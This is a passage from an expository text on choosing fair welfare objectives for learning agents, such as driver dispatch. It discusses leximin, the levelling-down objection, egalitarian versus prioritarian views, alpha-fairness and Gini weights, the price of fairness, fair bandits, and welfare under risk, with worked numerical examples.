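Leximin correctly ranks (1, 5) above (1, 1), because the lowest returns are equal and the second-lowest is 5 rather than 1. This ranking is hard for a learner to use because no real-valued function can represent it exactly when returns can take any value in a range. A designer can instead maximize the lowest return plus ε times the total. With ε = 0.01, (1, 5) scores 1.06 and (1, 1) scores 1.02. Every driver has a marginal weight of at least ε, so the objective satisfies strong Pareto.

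Besides breaking ties, however, the extra term puts (0.9, 20), with a score of about 1.11, above (1, 5), although the worst-off driver earns less. A smaller ε makes such trades rarer, but it also makes levelling down harder to detect. The difference between 1.06 and 1.02 is only 0.04, and an agent whose estimates are off by 0.1 may miss it. Like maximin, the combined objective ignores transfers among drivers above the minimum, whereas decreasing rank weights would reward them.

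John Rawls's difference principle, which judges inequalities by what they do for the worst off, has the same ambiguity. Temkin observes in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that one version allows some gains that go only to the better off. In other passages, Rawls seems to forbid any inequality that doesn't contribute to the prospects of the least fortunate, which would forbid (1, 5) if (1, 1) were available.

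### Better in one respect

Parfit asks us to suppose that the better off suffer some misfortune and become as badly off as everybody else. If inequality is bad in itself, then its disappearance "must be in one way a change for the better" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Many people find that absurd. Temkin gives a harsher example, in which half the people in one world are blind and everybody in another world is. Blinding the sighted would turn the first world into the second, and critics of egalitarianism deny that the resulting equality would be any reason to do it.

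A moderate pluralist egalitarian ranks the half-blind world higher, as strong Pareto requires, but still thinks the all-blind world is better with respect to equality. On this view, the harm to the sighted outweighs that advantage. People who raise the levelling-down objection deny that it is an advantage at all. A designer who says "inequality is bad in itself, but all my marginal weights are positive" has shown only that the harm always outweighs the advantage.

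Some egalitarians deny that their view implies any advantage in levelling down. Weber reports an argument by Tom Christiano that equality in some good makes sense as an ideal only if more of that good is better than less. On this understanding, the loss of well-being in moving from (1, 5) to (1, 1) counts even from a purely egalitarian standpoint, so the levelled-down outcome isn't better in egalitarian terms. Temkin mentions another possibility, which Andrew Williams called conditional egalitarianism, that equality might add value in some circumstances and none in others, such as when everybody is blind. This avoids the levelling-down objection, but its defenders need to explain why the value disappears in exactly the cases that raise the objection.

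*What Is the Difference Between (Moderate) Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism?* (Jensen, 2003) proposes a different definition of egalitarianism. An egalitarian can hold that a benefit to a person counts for more the worse off that person is relative to others, instead of treating equality as a separate good. This definition does not give rise to the Levelling Down Objection. Generalized Gini welfare with positive weights fits the definition well. The best-off driver's income has a low weight because of that driver's rank, but taking some of it away still removes value and adds none.

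### Every such ranking as a total minus inequality

The decomposition theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, covers every welfarist ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton and continuity. (A welfarist ranking depends only on how well off people are, and satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity.) Any such ranking can take the form

total well-being − I,

where I is some measure of inequality. The theorem therefore applies to concave sums, including those that designers choose for purely prioritarian reasons.

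The equally distributed equivalent gives a simple way to build the index. Giving everybody the lowest level in a distribution would be no better than the distribution itself, and giving everybody the highest level would be no worse. By continuity, some level e in between is exactly as good if everybody has it. With n people, the number n × e ranks distributions in the same order as the original welfare function. Now define

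I = total − n × e.

The index I behaves as a measure of inequality should. It is zero when everybody has the same amount, and a Pigou–Dalton transfer lowers it by raising e while leaving the total unchanged.

Nash welfare satisfies these conditions when returns are positive. The distribution (1, 9) has a product of 9 and a geometric mean of 3, so its Nash welfare is the same as if both drivers had 3. The table shows how the total and the index combine.

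| Returns | Total | Equally distributed equivalent | Inequality index | Total minus index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 10 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Levelling (1, 9) down to (1, 1) lowers total well-being by 8 and the index by 4. An egalitarian can describe this as a loss of 8 in well-being and a gain of 4 in equality, for a net loss of 4. Moderate pluralists reason about levelling down this way, and here their reasoning exactly fits a standard prioritarian objective.

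The marginal weights also have two readings. For two drivers, the score is 2√(u₁u₂) and the index is (√u₂ − √u₁)². At (1, 9), a small gain for the poorer driver raises the score by 3 per unit. A prioritarian can say that the gain counts three times because its recipient has so little, while an egalitarian can say that each unit adds 1 to the total and reduces inequality by 2. A small gain for the richer driver raises the score by 1/3 per unit, which the prioritarian can read as a benefit with a low weight and the egalitarian as 1 unit of well-being minus 2/3 of a unit of added inequality.

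### What a ranking reveals about reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether egalitarians and prioritarians must rank outcomes differently. According to Enflo's *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism* (2022), John Broome and Temkin think they must, while Marc Fleurbaey thinks they need not. Broome represents prioritarianism by a sum of concave transforms, which is separable. Jensen likewise suggests reserving the name "egalitarian" for rankings that are not separable. This proposal would make Nash welfare prioritarian and generalized Gini welfare egalitarian.

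The difference may not show with only two drivers. With rank weights of 3/4 and 1/4, generalized Gini welfare also gives (1, 9) an equally distributed equivalent of 3 and an inequality index of 4. Showing that one rule is separable and the other isn't requires a third driver.

Enflo sides with Fleurbaey and argues that egalitarians and prioritarians can use the same measures. In one argument, she proves that two minimal conditions are equivalent. The egalitarian condition requires a measure to rank the more equal of two distributions higher if they have the same total and number of people and differ only in two people's levels. The prioritarian condition requires a measure to count a benefit as doing more good if it goes to the worse-off of two people.

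An example in the paper shows how a concern with inequality gives extra weight to the worst off. A distribution's score is its total minus the sum of the gaps between all pairs, so (3, 2, 1) scores 6 − 4 = 2. Giving 1 more to the worst-off person raises the score to 5, while giving 1 more to the best-off person lowers it to 1. Both gifts add 1 to the total, but the first reduces the sum of the gaps by 2 and the second increases it by 2, so the score changes three times as much when the worst-off person gains.

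The same example shows that the minimal prioritarian condition is too weak to rule out levelling down. The best-off person has a negative marginal weight, so lowering the highest level improves the score. The measure still meets the condition, because helping the worst-off person improves the score more than helping the best-off person does. Most prioritarians would reject this measure, since Parfit's view holds that benefits are good whoever receives them. Enflo makes a good case that the two sides can share their measures, but those who want to exclude levelling down must add strong Pareto separately.

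Fleurbaey's position seems right about a learning agent's objective. A program that computes 2√(u₁u₂) and one that computes u₁ + u₂ − (√u₂ − √u₁)² give every pair of returns the same score and every driver the same marginal weight, so they reward the same behaviour. Nothing in either objective corresponds to thinking that (1, 1) is better in one respect. The Levelling Down Objection applies to the reasons people give for an objective, and a company can adopt Nash welfare without settling whether inequality is bad in itself.

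The two programs are equivalent as written, but the reasons for choosing one become important again when somebody revises the objective. The second program contains an explicit inequality term, and an engineer who thinks that inequality is bad in itself may want to multiply that term by 1.5. At (1, 9), the richer driver's marginal weight then drops from 1/3 to zero, and at greater inequality it is negative. The distribution (1, 25) scores 26 − 1.5 × 16 = 2, while (1, 9) scores 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4, so the agent gains by levelling down from (1, 25) to (1, 9). An engineer who chose Nash welfare because benefits matter more to the worse off would more naturally raise α, which leaves every weight positive.

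### Must a better outcome be better for somebody?

Temkin thinks the Levelling Down Objection gets much of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan. Under the Slogan, one outcome can be better or worse than another in some respect only if it is better or worse for somebody in some respect. Nobody gains when (1, 5) becomes (1, 1), so if the Slogan is true, nothing about the change can be good. Temkin argues that the Slogan is false.

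One of his counterexamples adapts Parfit's non-identity problem. A generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Waiting would leave the parents slightly worse off, but their children would fare much better. The two policies produce different children, because a child conceived years later is a different person. The children of the wasteful policy would never have existed under the other one, so it isn't worse for them, and it's better for their parents. The Slogan therefore implies that the wasteful policy is not worse in any respect, though most people would say that it clearly is.

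A defender can restrict the Slogan to outcomes that contain the same people, as strong Pareto already does. Temkin's next case is meant to show that this restriction isn't enough. It compares two afterlives for the same saints and sinners. In the first, the saints are at, say, 8 and the sinners at 2. In the second, the saints are still at 8 but the sinners are at 10. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, but anyone who thinks people should fare in proportion to how well they have behaved will find something wrong with it. Temkin counts Aristotle and Kant among those who have held such a view.

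A defender of the Slogan could say that undeserved success is bad for the sinners in some way they don't notice. Temkin replies that an egalitarian could then say the same about inequality, and the Slogan would no longer count against equality. Levelling down also benefits somebody if a person's deepest desires include living in an equal society and fulfilling such desires makes a life go better. In that case it may be levelling down in income, but it isn't in well-being.

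These cases make the Slogan doubtful as a general truth, but they don't show that equality can make an outcome better while benefiting nobody. One can believe that desert matters in this way without believing that equality does. Temkin accepts that a world where everybody is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, a conclusion critics find absurd. He doesn't think anyone should blind the sighted, because "Equality is not all that matters."

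The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two answers to Temkin from the prioritarian Nils Holtug, one of which doesn't rely on the Slogan. Everybody, including those at the bottom, is worse off in the distribution (1, 1, 5, 5) than in (3, 7, 10, 15), yet an egalitarian may have to call the first better in one respect because its gaps are smaller. Holtug thinks this ignores the plight of the worse off, which should be central to a theory of distribution.

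The first distribution is more equal by some measures but not by others. Its variance is 4, against about 19 for the second, but its Gini coefficient is higher, at 0.33 against 0.28. An egalitarian who measures inequality relative to the mean can therefore deny that the first is better in any respect. Holtug's point still holds if we replace the first distribution with (2, 2, 2, 2), because everybody is worse off than in the second, (3, 7, 10, 15), and no measure of inequality ranks the second as more equal.

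The original numbers also show why one should be careful about reading separate values into a welfare function. When levelling down changes (3, 7, 10, 15) to (1, 1, 5, 5), the inequality index from the decomposition of Nash welfare falls from about 5.0 to 3.1. But the same function can also be written as the total times one minus Atkinson's index, and that index rises from about 0.14 to 0.25. Both forms rank the distributions identically, so the ranking does not determine whether levelling down improves equality.

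Holtug's other answer replaces the Slogan with a wider principle. One outcome can be better than another in some respect only if it would be better for somebody who exists in it, or if the other outcome would be worse for somebody who exists in that other outcome. A matching condition applies to being worse. If the parents wait, the happier children will exist, and one can say that existing is better for them than never existing, so the wasteful policy can count as worse. Levelling down still cannot be better in any respect, because it benefits nobody in either outcome.

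This solution assumes that existence can be better for a person than never existing, which Broome and others dispute. It also doesn't resolve the case of the saints and sinners. When both outcomes contain the same people, the wide principle gives the same answer as the Slogan, so it still implies that nothing is wrong with the afterlife in which the sinners do better.

*Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* offers a more promising basis for the objection here. It accepts that some ideals can make an outcome better without benefiting anybody, but distinguishes ideals whose value is tied to individuals in a particular way from ideals whose value is not. Desert seems to be tied to individuals, because a sinner can fare better than he deserves however others fare, whereas inequality exists only between people. Someone who accepts this distinction can object to undeserved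 success and still find nothing good in levelling down. Committed egalitarians will ask why relations between people shouldn't matter too, and the distinction alone doesn't answer that question.

### Whether prioritarians face the same objection

Some philosophers have argued that prioritarianism doesn't escape the Levelling Down Objection either. *Giving Up Levelling Down* (Brown 2003) holds that egalitarians must find value even in equality that comes about only by levelling down. Weber explains that Brown's account of being better in some respect has a similar consequence for prioritarians. Roughly, one outcome is better than another in respect of equality if the difference in equality would make it better overall, were there no other relevant difference. Prioritarians rank (5, 5) above (1, 9), which has the same total, so they seem committed to saying that (1, 1) is also better than (1,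 9) in respect of equality.

Weber replies that equality has no value of its own for prioritarians, so the levelled-down outcome isn't better in prioritarian terms. The test also doesn't isolate any value prioritarians might attach to equality itself. The change from (1, 9) to (5, 5) increases equality, but it also moves 4 units of well-being from a person high on the scale to a person low on it. That transfer is the relevant difference for a prioritarian, and one can't hold it fixed while varying equality.

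Temkin takes a different argument from Ingmar Persson. People who accept the spirit of the Slogan, that outcomes matter only through their effects on people, might also accept a principle Temkin calls Improvement, which says that how much a change improves an outcome depends only on how much it benefits people in total. Prioritarians must reject Improvement because, starting from (1, 9), they think it better to move to (2, 9) than to (1, 10), although the total benefit is 1 unit in both cases. Temkin suggests that people who reject Improvement have little reason to use the Slogan against egalitarians, though he says he isn't completely sure what to make of the argument.

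Marginal weights help show why a prioritarian can accept the Slogan and reject Improvement. Improvement requires everybody's weight to be equal. The Slogan requires only that a benefit never count against an outcome and that a pure loss never count in its favour. Unequal weights meet that requirement as long as they are positive. Improvement therefore doesn't follow from the Slogan, though both may appeal to the same people.

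Persson has also argued that levelling down raises the average moral value of benefits. With g(u) = √u, the well-being in (1, 9) has a moral value of 1 + 3 = 4, or 0.4 per unit. In (1, 1), the value is 2, or 1 per unit. The average rises because levelling down removes the units with the least moral value. Weber accepts the arithmetic but thinks the higher average doesn't matter, because prioritarians value the total, which has fallen from 4 to 2. Levelling down might also raise people's average height, which prioritarians wouldn't have to welcome either.

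In *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, Porter (2011) finds that Persson's argument tacitly assumes that anyone indifferent to changes in the average value of benefits must also be indifferent to changes in their overall value. This assumption looks hard to defend, since a shopkeeper can want the highest total profit without caring about the average profit on each sale.

Persson (2011), in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare Diffusion*, answers Porter and argues that prioritarians face a worse problem than egalitarians. He doesn't find the Levelling Down Objection serious, but he thinks prioritarianism also implies that it is in one respect better if a solitary person is at a lower level. If moral value is the square root of welfare, one person's welfare of 9 has a moral value of 3, or 1/3 per unit, while a welfare of 1 has a moral value of 1 per unit. An egalitarian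 has no reason to welcome the drop from 9 to 1, because inequality requires at least two people.

Persson attributes this implication to the desirability of welfare diffusion, a problem that concave sums have with populations of different sizes. Weber's answer still works for the solitary person, because a prioritarian compares 3 with 1 and does not use the value per unit. That ratio would matter only if a designer made an agent maximize it, and the agent would then do best by pushing everybody's return towards zero.

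## How much may the better off lose for a small gain to the worse off?

Strong Pareto rules out lowering (1, 100) to (1, 1), but it doesn't apply if the poorer driver gains anything. A change from (1, 100) to (1.1, 1.4) leaves the richer driver 98.6 worse off and the poorer one 0.1 better off. Because each outcome is better for one driver, a Pareto-monotone welfare function may rank the two either way. An objective can therefore come very close to rewarding levelling down without violating the principle.

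### The same small gain under seven objectives

Suppose the dispatcher can raise the poorer driver's return from 1 to 1.1 by lowering the richer driver's return from 100. The table shows the return at which the richer driver's loss exactly cancels the poorer driver's gain. The dispatcher makes the change if the richer driver would be left with more than that.

| Objective | Richer driver's break-even return | Loss per unit that the poorer driver gains |
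|---|---|---|
| Total return | 99.9 | 1 |
| Gini welfare, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 99.8 | 2 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 0.5 | 99.0 | 9.7 |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | 90.9 | 91 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 9.9 | 901 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 5 | 1.33 | 987 |
| Maximin | 1 | 990 |

With α = 2, each driver contributes −1/u to the sum. If x is the break-even return, then, leaving out the minus signs,

1/1 + 1/100 = 1/1.1 + 1/x.

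The left side is 1.01 and 1/1.1 is about 0.909, so 1/x is about 0.101 and x is about 9.9. Under maximin, the richer driver's return can fall to any value above 1, even below the poorer driver's new return of 1.1, because the lowest return is still higher than before.

When α is above 1, the agent may accept any loss to the richer driver in return for a small gain to the poorer one. With α = 2, the distribution (1.1, 11) scores −1/1.1 − 1/11 = −1, while (1, X) scores −1 − 1/X, which is lower however large X is. The agent therefore prefers (1.1, 11) to (1, 1,000,000). The transform has a ceiling, so even an unlimited gain to the richer driver adds only a limited amount to the sum. When α is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and a large enough gain to the richer driver always outweighs the poorer driver's loss.

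### Capping the exchange rate

Under Gini welfare, a unit gained by the worst-off driver adds at most w₁, and a unit lost by anybody else subtracts at least wₙ, the smallest weight. Gini welfare therefore allows the others to lose, in total, at most w₁/wₙ times what the worst-off driver gains. If the loss changes the order of the drivers, the exchange only becomes less favourable. Under alpha-fairness, the ratio between two drivers' marginal weights is the ratio between their returns raised to the power α, which grows without limit as the gap widens.

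Despite the cap, Gini welfare sometimes allows larger losses than Nash welfare. If the drivers have 99 and 100, Nash welfare allows the richer one to lose about 0.101 so that the other can gain 0.1, whereas the Gini weights allow a loss of 0.2. The cap can also rise with the number of drivers. With the weights that correspond to the ordinary Gini coefficient, the cap w₁/wₙ is 2n − 1, which is 3 for two drivers and 199 for a hundred.

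A concave sum can have a cap too, if the designer chooses a different curve. Lumer (2005), in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, recommends exponential curves. He measures well-being on a scale from 0, for a life equivalent to never having lived, to 1, for an extremely good life that people rarely attain. On this scale his transform is

g(u) = (k/(k − 1)) × (1 − k^(−u)), with k above 1.

The slope at 0 is k times the slope at 1, so k is the largest exchange rate between any two people on the scale. One of the plotted curves has k = 19. So alpha-fairness has unlimited exchange rates, but not every form of prioritarianism does.

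### Too demanding or too weak

The usual objection to very strong priority for the worse off is the headache case, in which, under leximin, one man's slightly worse headaches outweigh curing any number of other people of a serious illness. Lumer calls leximin "tremendously inefficient", and hardhearted even towards the second worst-off person. Like Nagel, he thinks the better off should be favoured once their benefit is sufficiently larger or enough of them would benefit.

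Alpha-fairness handles the headache case well. Suppose the man is at 5 and drops to 4.9 without the pill, and the others are at 5.1 and rise to 10 if cured. With α = 2, the agent cures the others even if there is only one of them. It would give the man the pill instead of curing one person only if α were above about 25, and instead of curing a thousand people only if α were above about 174. This is because the people are almost equally badly off, so their marginal weights are almost equal.

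The problem is more serious when the gap between drivers is wide. With α = 2, the agent would let nine drivers fall from 100 to 50 to raise one driver from 1 to 1.1, a total loss of 450 for a gain of 0.1. It would not do this if ten drivers had to lose that much. The trade is easier to defend if returns are in dollars than if they measure well-being, because a gain of 0.1 in well-being already includes everything the money does for the poorer driver.

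The opposite complaint is that weak priority changes very little. With α = 0.1, a driver who has 1 gets only 1.6 times the weight of one who has 100. Under Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, taking 0.3 from the richer driver to give the poorer one 0.1 would lower welfare, although the poorer driver would gain 10 per cent and the richer would lose 0.3 per cent.

Avoiding both complaints with a single α can be hard. An α just high enough to favor moving Nagel's family to the city, where one child gains 1 and the other loses 5, would let the richer driver in the table fall from 100 to about 14. Gini weights with a ratio slightly above 5 to 1 also favor the city but let the richer driver fall only to about 99.5. Their drawback is that they apply the same ratio even when the two drivers have 99 and 100. Someone who dislikes all of these results has a reason to look for another curve, such as Lumer's.

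### Finding out how much priority people want

A designer can ask people directly about leaky transfers, in which the giver loses more than the recipient gains. Suppose one driver earns twice as much as another, and the designer asks how many cents the better-paid driver may lose so that the other gains one. Under alpha-fairness the answer is 2^α, so someone who says 2 has an α of 1, and someone who says 4 has an α of 2. The designer can test the formula by asking again about a driver who earns four times as much as the other. Someone who first said 4 should now say 16 under alpha-fairness or 4 again under Gini weights, so an answer of 6 would fit neither family.

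In a 2002–2004 survey, Lumer asked 79 students and future philosophy teachers in Tuscany to choose between distributions of the same form as (0.75, 0.75, 0) and (1, 0.25, 0.25). The totals were equal apart from small rounding errors, which favoured the first distribution. Still, 81 per cent chose the second, and 13.9 per cent chose the first. Lumer takes this as support for prioritarianism, since all his prioritarian curves rank the second distribution higher.

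Gini weights that fall in equal steps, such as 3, 2 and 1, give the two distributions equal scores, while weights of 4, 2 and 1 give a higher score to the one that most people chose. The survey suggests that weights should fall fastest at the bottom of the distribution. But it gives little evidence of how strong the priority should be, because even very slightly prioritarian curves of Lumer's kind favour the popular choice, and the sample was small and unusual.

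Other pairs do help to set the strength. Lumer suggests that a prioritarian might narrowly prefer (0.3, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), yet prefer (0.2, 0.2) to (0.6, 0). No alpha-fair objective gives both answers, because the second choice doubles every number in the first, and doubling doesn't change an alpha-fair ranking. Lumer's exponential curve gives both if k is between about 11 and 123.

One can also infer the parameter from decisions people have already made instead of asking them. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) assume that a decision maker has been maximizing a power mean, perhaps with larger weights for some people, and search for the parameter and weights that best explain the choices. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only moderately with the number of people. They tested the method on realistic utilities for 18 people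 involved in a food-donation service, including donors, volunteers and recipients, but they generated the noisy choices themselves from a parameter they had picked, then tried to recover it.

Their estimates of the parameter varied considerably when the choices were generated at α = 2.62, but were more consistent at α = −0.62, a value that favours the better off. They suggest that when priority to the worse off is strong, changing the parameter has less effect on how well the model fits the choices. The method therefore seems least reliable for the values that a designer worried about demandingness most needs to distinguish. Even a perfect estimate would only show the preferences of past officials, who may have given the worse off too little.

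A designer can also put off choosing α and offer decision makers a menu of policies. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) build a small set of policies so that, for every α from 0 to infinity, at least one scores close to the best possible. A policy's score is its power mean, which never falls as α decreases. Suppose a policy's score at a high α is at least 90 per cent of the best possible score at a lower α. The policy must then score at least 90 per cent of the best possible at every α in between, so the search can skip those values.

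In a simulation of aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, one policy guaranteed about 71 per cent of the best score across all values of α, and four policies guaranteed 99.8 per cent. In a task based on a real health programme for mothers in India, where health workers can call only some of the women each week, one policy reached 92 per cent and seven reached almost exactly 100 per cent. In both cases the algorithm chose from a fixed set of trained policies.

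The staff can then see how each policy treats different age and education groups, which is easier to judge than a value of α. But a menu that is nearly complete by score can still leave out an option that matters to somebody. The outcomes (1, 100) and (1.1, 90.9) have almost the same Nash welfare, so a menu needs only one of them, even though the two drivers clearly prefer different ones.

### The price of fairness

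Some designers would rather start from what fairness costs. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define this cost as the share of the highest possible total that is lost under a fair objective:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair objective) / highest total.

They studied proportional fairness, which maximizes Nash welfare, and max-min fairness. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the analysis to every positive α. They assume that blends of achievable outcomes are also achievable, and that everybody could reach the same maximum if the planner served only them. The price for n people is then at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness. Their general formula gives these upper limits:

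| People | Proportional fairness (α = 1) | α = 2 | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 56.3% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 90.0% | 96.1% |

A network like Mo and Walrand's shows how the price of fairness can be so high. Suppose ten links in a row each have a capacity of 1. Ten short connections use one link each, and ninety long connections use all ten. Total throughput is highest, at 10, when every short connection gets 1 and the long ones get nothing. Proportional fairness gives each short connection 0.1 and each long one 0.01, for a total of 1.9, which is 81 per cent lower. Together, the short connections lose 9 units and the long ones gain 0.9.

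Whether this is too much depends on the moral view. A utilitarian will see a waste of 8.1 units, but a prioritarian can point out that ninety users now have a connection and that the ten short ones still get ten times as much each. Measuring the loss in utilitarian terms can't by itself show that an objective is too demanding.

With two people, proportional fairness reduces total utility by at most 6.7 per cent from the highest possible total. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) proved this limit in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, improving on the earlier 8.6 per cent, and showed that it can go no lower. In a worst case, the highest total is 1.268, from utilities of (1, 0.268), while proportional fairness selects about (0.683, 0.5), which totals 1.183.

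The limits are higher when people's maximum returns differ, and highest when one person could gain a lot and everyone else very little. Rescaling everyone's returns to the same maximum would avoid this, but Cao and colleagues note that it makes sense only if the numbers merely represent each person's preferences. It isn't appropriate for money or years of life, which people can compare directly.

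A designer can use these worst cases to choose α. For large n, the share of the highest total that an alpha-fair objective is guaranteed to preserve shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)), so it shrinks faster when α is higher. Bertsimas and colleagues also measure how far the lowest return can fall below its level under max-min fairness. The share of that level guaranteed to remain shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α), so it shrinks more slowly when α is higher. The two rates are equal when α is about 1.62. A manager who wants to limit both losses might choose this value, but the equal rates don't justify it morally, because choosing α this way treats the two kinds of loss as equally important.

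Bertsimas and colleagues think a choice based on worst cases suits organizations that need one rule for many different problems, such as an air-traffic authority dealing with rival airlines. They mention that the same curves could instead be drawn from historical data, which may give a much smaller loss in total utility. Cao and colleagues cite work by Dickerson and others that found a small loss in the standard model of kidney exchange. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) raises the same issue for max-min fairness and cites a construction that, under restrictive assumptions, brings total utility close to its maximum in large problems.

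### The cost of learning fairly

Fairness can also lead to losses when people's interests don't conflict, because an agent has to learn what works by trying it on somebody first. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) studies these losses in a multi-armed bandit problem. An agent treats T patients one after another and chooses one of k treatments for each. It observes only the result of the treatment it chose, and no treatment is harmful on average. The best treatment is the same for everybody, but the agent doesn't know which it is.

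An ordinary learner maximizes the average benefit, so it can give early patients poor treatments and make up for this later. Sarkar and colleagues instead take the power mean of the patients' expected benefits. Their measure of loss, called regret, is the gap between this mean and the benefit that everybody would expect from the best treatment. They asked how small any algorithm can keep the regret in the worst case. For α above 1, the answer is of the order of

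σ√(k^max(1, α−1) / T),

where σ measures how noisy the results are. They prove that no algorithm can do better than this, and give one that matches it up to logarithmic factors.

The exponent of k is 1 for α up to 2, as it is for the ordinary average, and larger for α above 2. With ten treatments, the expression is σ√(10/T) at α = 2 and σ√(1000/T) at α = 4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent needs about a hundred times as many patients at α = 4 to give the same guarantee.

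The proof uses a case in which only one of k treatments has any benefit. At first the agent can only guess, so a patient's expected benefit is 1/k of what the best treatment would give. With ten treatments and α = 4, one such patient adds as much to the sum inside the power mean as a thousand patients who receive the best treatment. Because the power is negative, a larger sum means lower welfare, and later successes can do little to make up for the early patients' low expected benefits.

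Better exploration can still reduce the loss. The best earlier algorithm began by trying all treatments equally often, and its guarantee was worse by a factor of √k when α was 2 or more. The new algorithm orders the treatments randomly and tries those near the front more often, until it finds one that very likely has some benefit. It then pairs each risky trial with a use of that treatment, which keeps patients' expected benefit from falling too low while it searches for the best one.

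This loss from learning is different from the price of fairness that Bertsimas and colleagues defined. If the agent knew the best treatment, giving it to everybody would maximize both the total and the lowest expected benefit, so the price of fairness would be zero. A dispatcher that must divide a limited number of trips while learning where the riders are could face both losses, and the bandit result covers only the loss from learning.

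## Average first or transform first: fairness under risk

So far each policy has led to one known list of returns. In practice, a dispatcher can't predict who will ask for a ride, and it may randomize its own choices, so each policy leads to many possible lists, each with some probability. To score a policy, a designer can either average each driver's return and compute welfare from the averages, or compute welfare for each possible list and average the results. The order makes no difference to a plain total, but it matters for welfare functions that favour the worse off. If the designer computes welfare first, the agent may choose a policy under which every driver expects to earn less than under another available policy.

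### Three rules

Philosophers distinguish three ways to apply prioritarianism to risky choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, all three use the same concave transform g and differ in when they average. Write E for the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The welfare of expected returns is

g(E[u₁]) + … + g(E[uₙ]).

Philosophers call this rule ex ante prioritarianism, because it depends on people's prospects before anyone knows how things turn out. The expected sum of transforms, or ex post prioritarianism, is

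E[g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ)].

The remaining rule finds the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome and then averages those levels.

The expected sum and the expected equivalent are both forms of expected welfare, and they rank outcomes that involve no risk in the same order. They can rank gambles differently, because an average depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order. The table shows this for two drivers and Nash welfare, where g is the logarithm and the equally distributed equivalent is the geometric mean. Each gamble is a fair coin flip.

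| | Both get 1 or both get 9 | One gets 1, the other 9 | Both get 4 for sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of expected returns | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected geometric mean | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Expected sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.77 |

Each driver expects 5 from either gamble, so the welfare of expected returns ranks both gambles above the sure 4. The expected geometric mean ranks the sure 4 above the gamble with opposite results and below the other, because only opposite results make the drivers unequal. The expected sum of logarithms ranks the sure 4 highest, even though the drivers would also be equal whichever way the first coin landed. It also gives the two gambles the same score, because each driver has an even chance of 1 or 9 in both, and the sum scores each driver separately, regardless of whether they get 1 at the same time.

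Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, discusses an example from John Broome that compares two prospects for two people. The first leads to well-being levels of (2, 2) or (1, 1), and the second leads to (2, 1) or (1, 2). Egalitarians should prefer the first because it guarantees equality. Rabinowicz argues that prioritarians should be indifferent, because they think each person's well-being contributes to the value of an outcome independently of how others fare.

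Replacing the geometric mean with a sum of logarithms for convenience therefore changes the objective whenever chance is involved. Using the raw product changes it in the opposite direction. If two drivers both get 1 or both get 9 with equal probability, the expected product is 41, compared with 36 if both get 6 for sure. An agent that maximizes the expected product would take the gamble, even though each driver gets less on average and the two are no more equal. Generalized Gini welfare avoids this ambiguity if its weights add up to 1, because its score is then already the equally distributed equivalent.

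### Carlie and Dave

Two conditions on choices under risk seem hard to deny. Under state dominance, one policy is better than another if it leads to a better outcome however the uncertain events turn out. Under ex ante Pareto, one policy is better than another if it gives somebody a better prospect and nobody a worse one. To apply ex ante Pareto, we need to know when one prospect is better for a person than another. The usual assumption, which the Encyclopedia calls Bernoulli, is that a prospect is as good for someone as their expected well-being.

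The Encyclopedia proves that no welfare function that satisfies Pigou–Dalton can meet both conditions. A coin toss will give Carlie and Dave the levels below, unless we choose a sure option that leaves both slightly under 50.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie, with the gamble | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Dave, with the gamble | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Each of them, with the sure option | 50 − ε | 50 − ε | 50 − ε |

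By Pigou–Dalton, (50, 50) is better than (80, 20) and better than (20, 80). By continuity, (50 − ε, 50 − ε) is also better than both if ε is small enough. The sure option therefore has the better outcome on heads and on tails, and state dominance requires us to choose it. But Carlie and Dave each expect more from the gamble, so ex ante Pareto requires us to choose that. No rule can satisfy both conditions. (If ε is zero, the argument works without continuity, because ex ante Pareto also says that prospects equally good for everyone are equally good overall.)

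The loss can be substantial. The equally distributed equivalent of (80, 20) is 45 if g is the square root, 40 under Nash welfare, and 35 under Gini welfare with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. An agent that maximizes expected Nash welfare would therefore give Carlie and Dave a sure 41 each instead of a gamble that gives each an expected 50. This levels down their prospects, since it makes the outcomes equal by making both people's prospects worse.

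Strong Pareto does not prevent this, because it compares outcomes one at a time. Under the sure option, Carlie loses 39 if the coin lands heads and gains 21 if it lands tails. Every marginal weight is positive, but Carlie's is low under heads, when Carlie is well off, and high under tails, when Carlie is badly off.

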